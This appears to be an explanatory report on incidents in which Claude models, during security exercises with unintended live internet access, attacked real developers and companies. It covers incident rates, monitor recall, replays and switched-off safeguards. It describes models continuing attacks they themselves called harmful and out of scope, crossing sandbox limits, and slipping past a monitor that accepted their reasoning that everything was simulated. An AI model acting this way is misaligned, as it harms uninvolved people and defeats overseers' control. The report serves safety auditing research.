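Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other kinds of tests, training runs and the logs of agents working under other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

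The four incidents consist of seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the situation, so one can calculate at least three rates.

| Where the runs came from | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 of 481 million | About 1.5 in 100 million |
| Security exercises in the first search | 6 of 141,000 | About 4 in 100,000 |
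| Mythos 5 in a simulated replica | 82% of 150 | About 8 in 10 |

The highest rate is more than 50 million times the lowest. All three can be correct, because they answer different questions.

Such incidents appeared at a rate of 1.5 in 100 million across a huge and varied collection of transcripts. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to cause one, because it had no connection to real systems or had a task it could finish properly. The collection included many transcripts from testing and training, so the rate is not an estimate of how often customers would encounter such incidents.

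The rate of 4 in 100,000 comes from exercises in which the models were supposed to attack something and might have had an outside connection, though some of these exercises may not have had one. Four of the six harmful runs were repetitions of one exercise, so counting incidents instead of runs would halve the rate to about 2 in 100,000.

The 82% rate in the replica measures how one model behaved once it was in the situation. It counts any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, and the program running the simulation actively pushed the model toward bad behavior. Five older or smaller Claude models had rates between 12% and 39%.

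The replica can't show how often the situation arises. If companies gave agents ten times as many impossible tasks with open internet access, the overall rate would rise tenfold without any change in the model.

The amount of activity in a "run" also varies. Each of the seven harmful runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while some of the other records may be brief logs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts, containing almost four million messages. In records like those, a rate per message would be about a hundred times lower than a rate per transcript.

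The counts of harmful runs also depend on how well the searches worked. Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the wider search after it knew what the incidents looked like. Another Anthropic monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

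### The cost of thinking of the situation

An auditor who already had the replica would have needed very little effort to find Mythos 5's misconduct. At a rate of 82%, one run would usually be enough, and two would give a 97% chance of seeing it. Someone reading transcripts at random would have needed about 23,500 from the first search, or 69 million from the wider one, to find one harmful run.

Before the incidents, auditors didn't have the replica. Doubling the runs of their existing tests would still have left them little chance of seeing this misconduct, because none of those tests combined an impossible security exercise with signs of a real internet connection. Their detection curve would have levelled off near zero. Reporting 500 hours of auditing instead of 250 would have falsely reassured readers.

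Anthropic has since added such exercises to its standard pre-release tests. Finding this behavior in Mythos 5 therefore now takes a couple of runs, whereas before it took more effort than the audit could manage. The model is the same, and the effort fell because the auditors know more.

The effort of thinking up a situation is much harder to measure than the effort of running a test. Nobody planned the search that turned up these situations. A configuration error created the one in Anthropic's exercises, and AISI's security staff learned of the attacks there when they noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Neither event can be used to estimate how many hours auditors would have needed to think of the situation themselves.

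Auditors could still make the effort more visible by reporting how much of it went into known tests and how much into devising new ones. They could also state how many new situations they tried and how many revealed something unexpected. If each of the last twenty exposed a serious fault, there are probably more to find. Finding none in twenty would be more reassuring, provided the situations differed in ways that matter. Blocking the official route was the strongest influence on misconduct in *Instrumental Choices*, so systematically varying features like that may take less effort than relying on imagination.

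A new situation may reveal faults in one model but not in another. Researchers at Anthropic caution that failure rates may differ between models partly because they did not find the setup most likely to bring out the same kind of failure in each. In the simulations built after the incidents, which model did worse depended on the task. In the capture-the-flag replica, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross them 70% of the time, compared with 59% for Mythos 5.

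### Replaying the incidents

AISI and Anthropic both restarted recorded runs from the middle and changed what the model knew. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the worst AISI run from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. A program without internet access imitated the outside world, and Mythos 5 worked from a summary of what it had done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

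With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would cause harm. The gap between their answers and their actions was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Interviewing a model is one of the easiest ways to audit it, but these results suggest that its answers can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task.

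Anthropic found a similar inconsistency in its own Mythos 5 incident. When it showed other copies of the model the results of each action, one at a time and without context, they judged that 79% came from real systems. But during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized the evidence as real after about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to admit the possibility of harm but didn't significantly change its behavior. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the live internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

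The model's own recent activity seemed to make it more likely to keep going. It stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A short test might therefore miss behavior that builds up over many hours, and long tests cost more to run. Anthropic is now extending its evaluations to runs of thousands of turns.

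Newer models mostly did better. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and recorded whether they went ahead on the next turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 hardly ever held back when it took over from the internal research model. In the full capture-the-flag replica, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In AISI's replays, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

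It is hard to tell how any of these models would behave outside a simulation. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its surroundings were fake, but a model that concludes the same in a replay is correct. In every harmful run of Anthropic's replica, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, so some of the newer models' harmful runs may have happened because the simulation was unconvincing.

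Another weakness of replays that start partway through an incident is that they place a model in misconduct already under way, often another model's. They may also fail to reproduce what happened. The internal research model originally stopped when it recognized a real company, but in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic thinks the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

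AISI's results allow a rough comparison between real and simulated conduct. In the real exercise, Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The simulations ranked the two models in the same order as the real exercise, but the simulated rates were more than twice as high, even though the simulations counted only the most serious step. Part of the difference may be that every simulation began with a record of failed attempts.

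Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when a model says its environment is simulated, because models also say this about real environments. They cite OpenAI's finding that a model expressed this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

### Safeguards that were switched off

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in both sets of incidents were intentionally run without cyber safeguards. Testers remove these filters to measure what a model can do. Anthropic believes similar misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the filters would be on.

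Anthropic tested what difference the safeguards would have made by running them on the transcripts of three incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three near the start, probably because the instructions described the task as an attack exercise. The filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript when Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, and a single flag can end a session. A separate safeguard for coding agents, which checks actions before they happen, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

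The argument that ordinary use is different is stronger for attacks like these than for overstepping in general. The coding tasks in which Mythos 5 tried to cross the limits of its sandbox 59% of the time involved work such as software and data engineering, not security exercises, and real users may well give an agent a task it can't complete within its permissions. Some customers also use Mythos 5 without Fable 5's filters, since Anthropic offers it by invitation for defensive security work.

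UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but could not say how likely it would be under other conditions. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that the question matters beyond evaluations because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.
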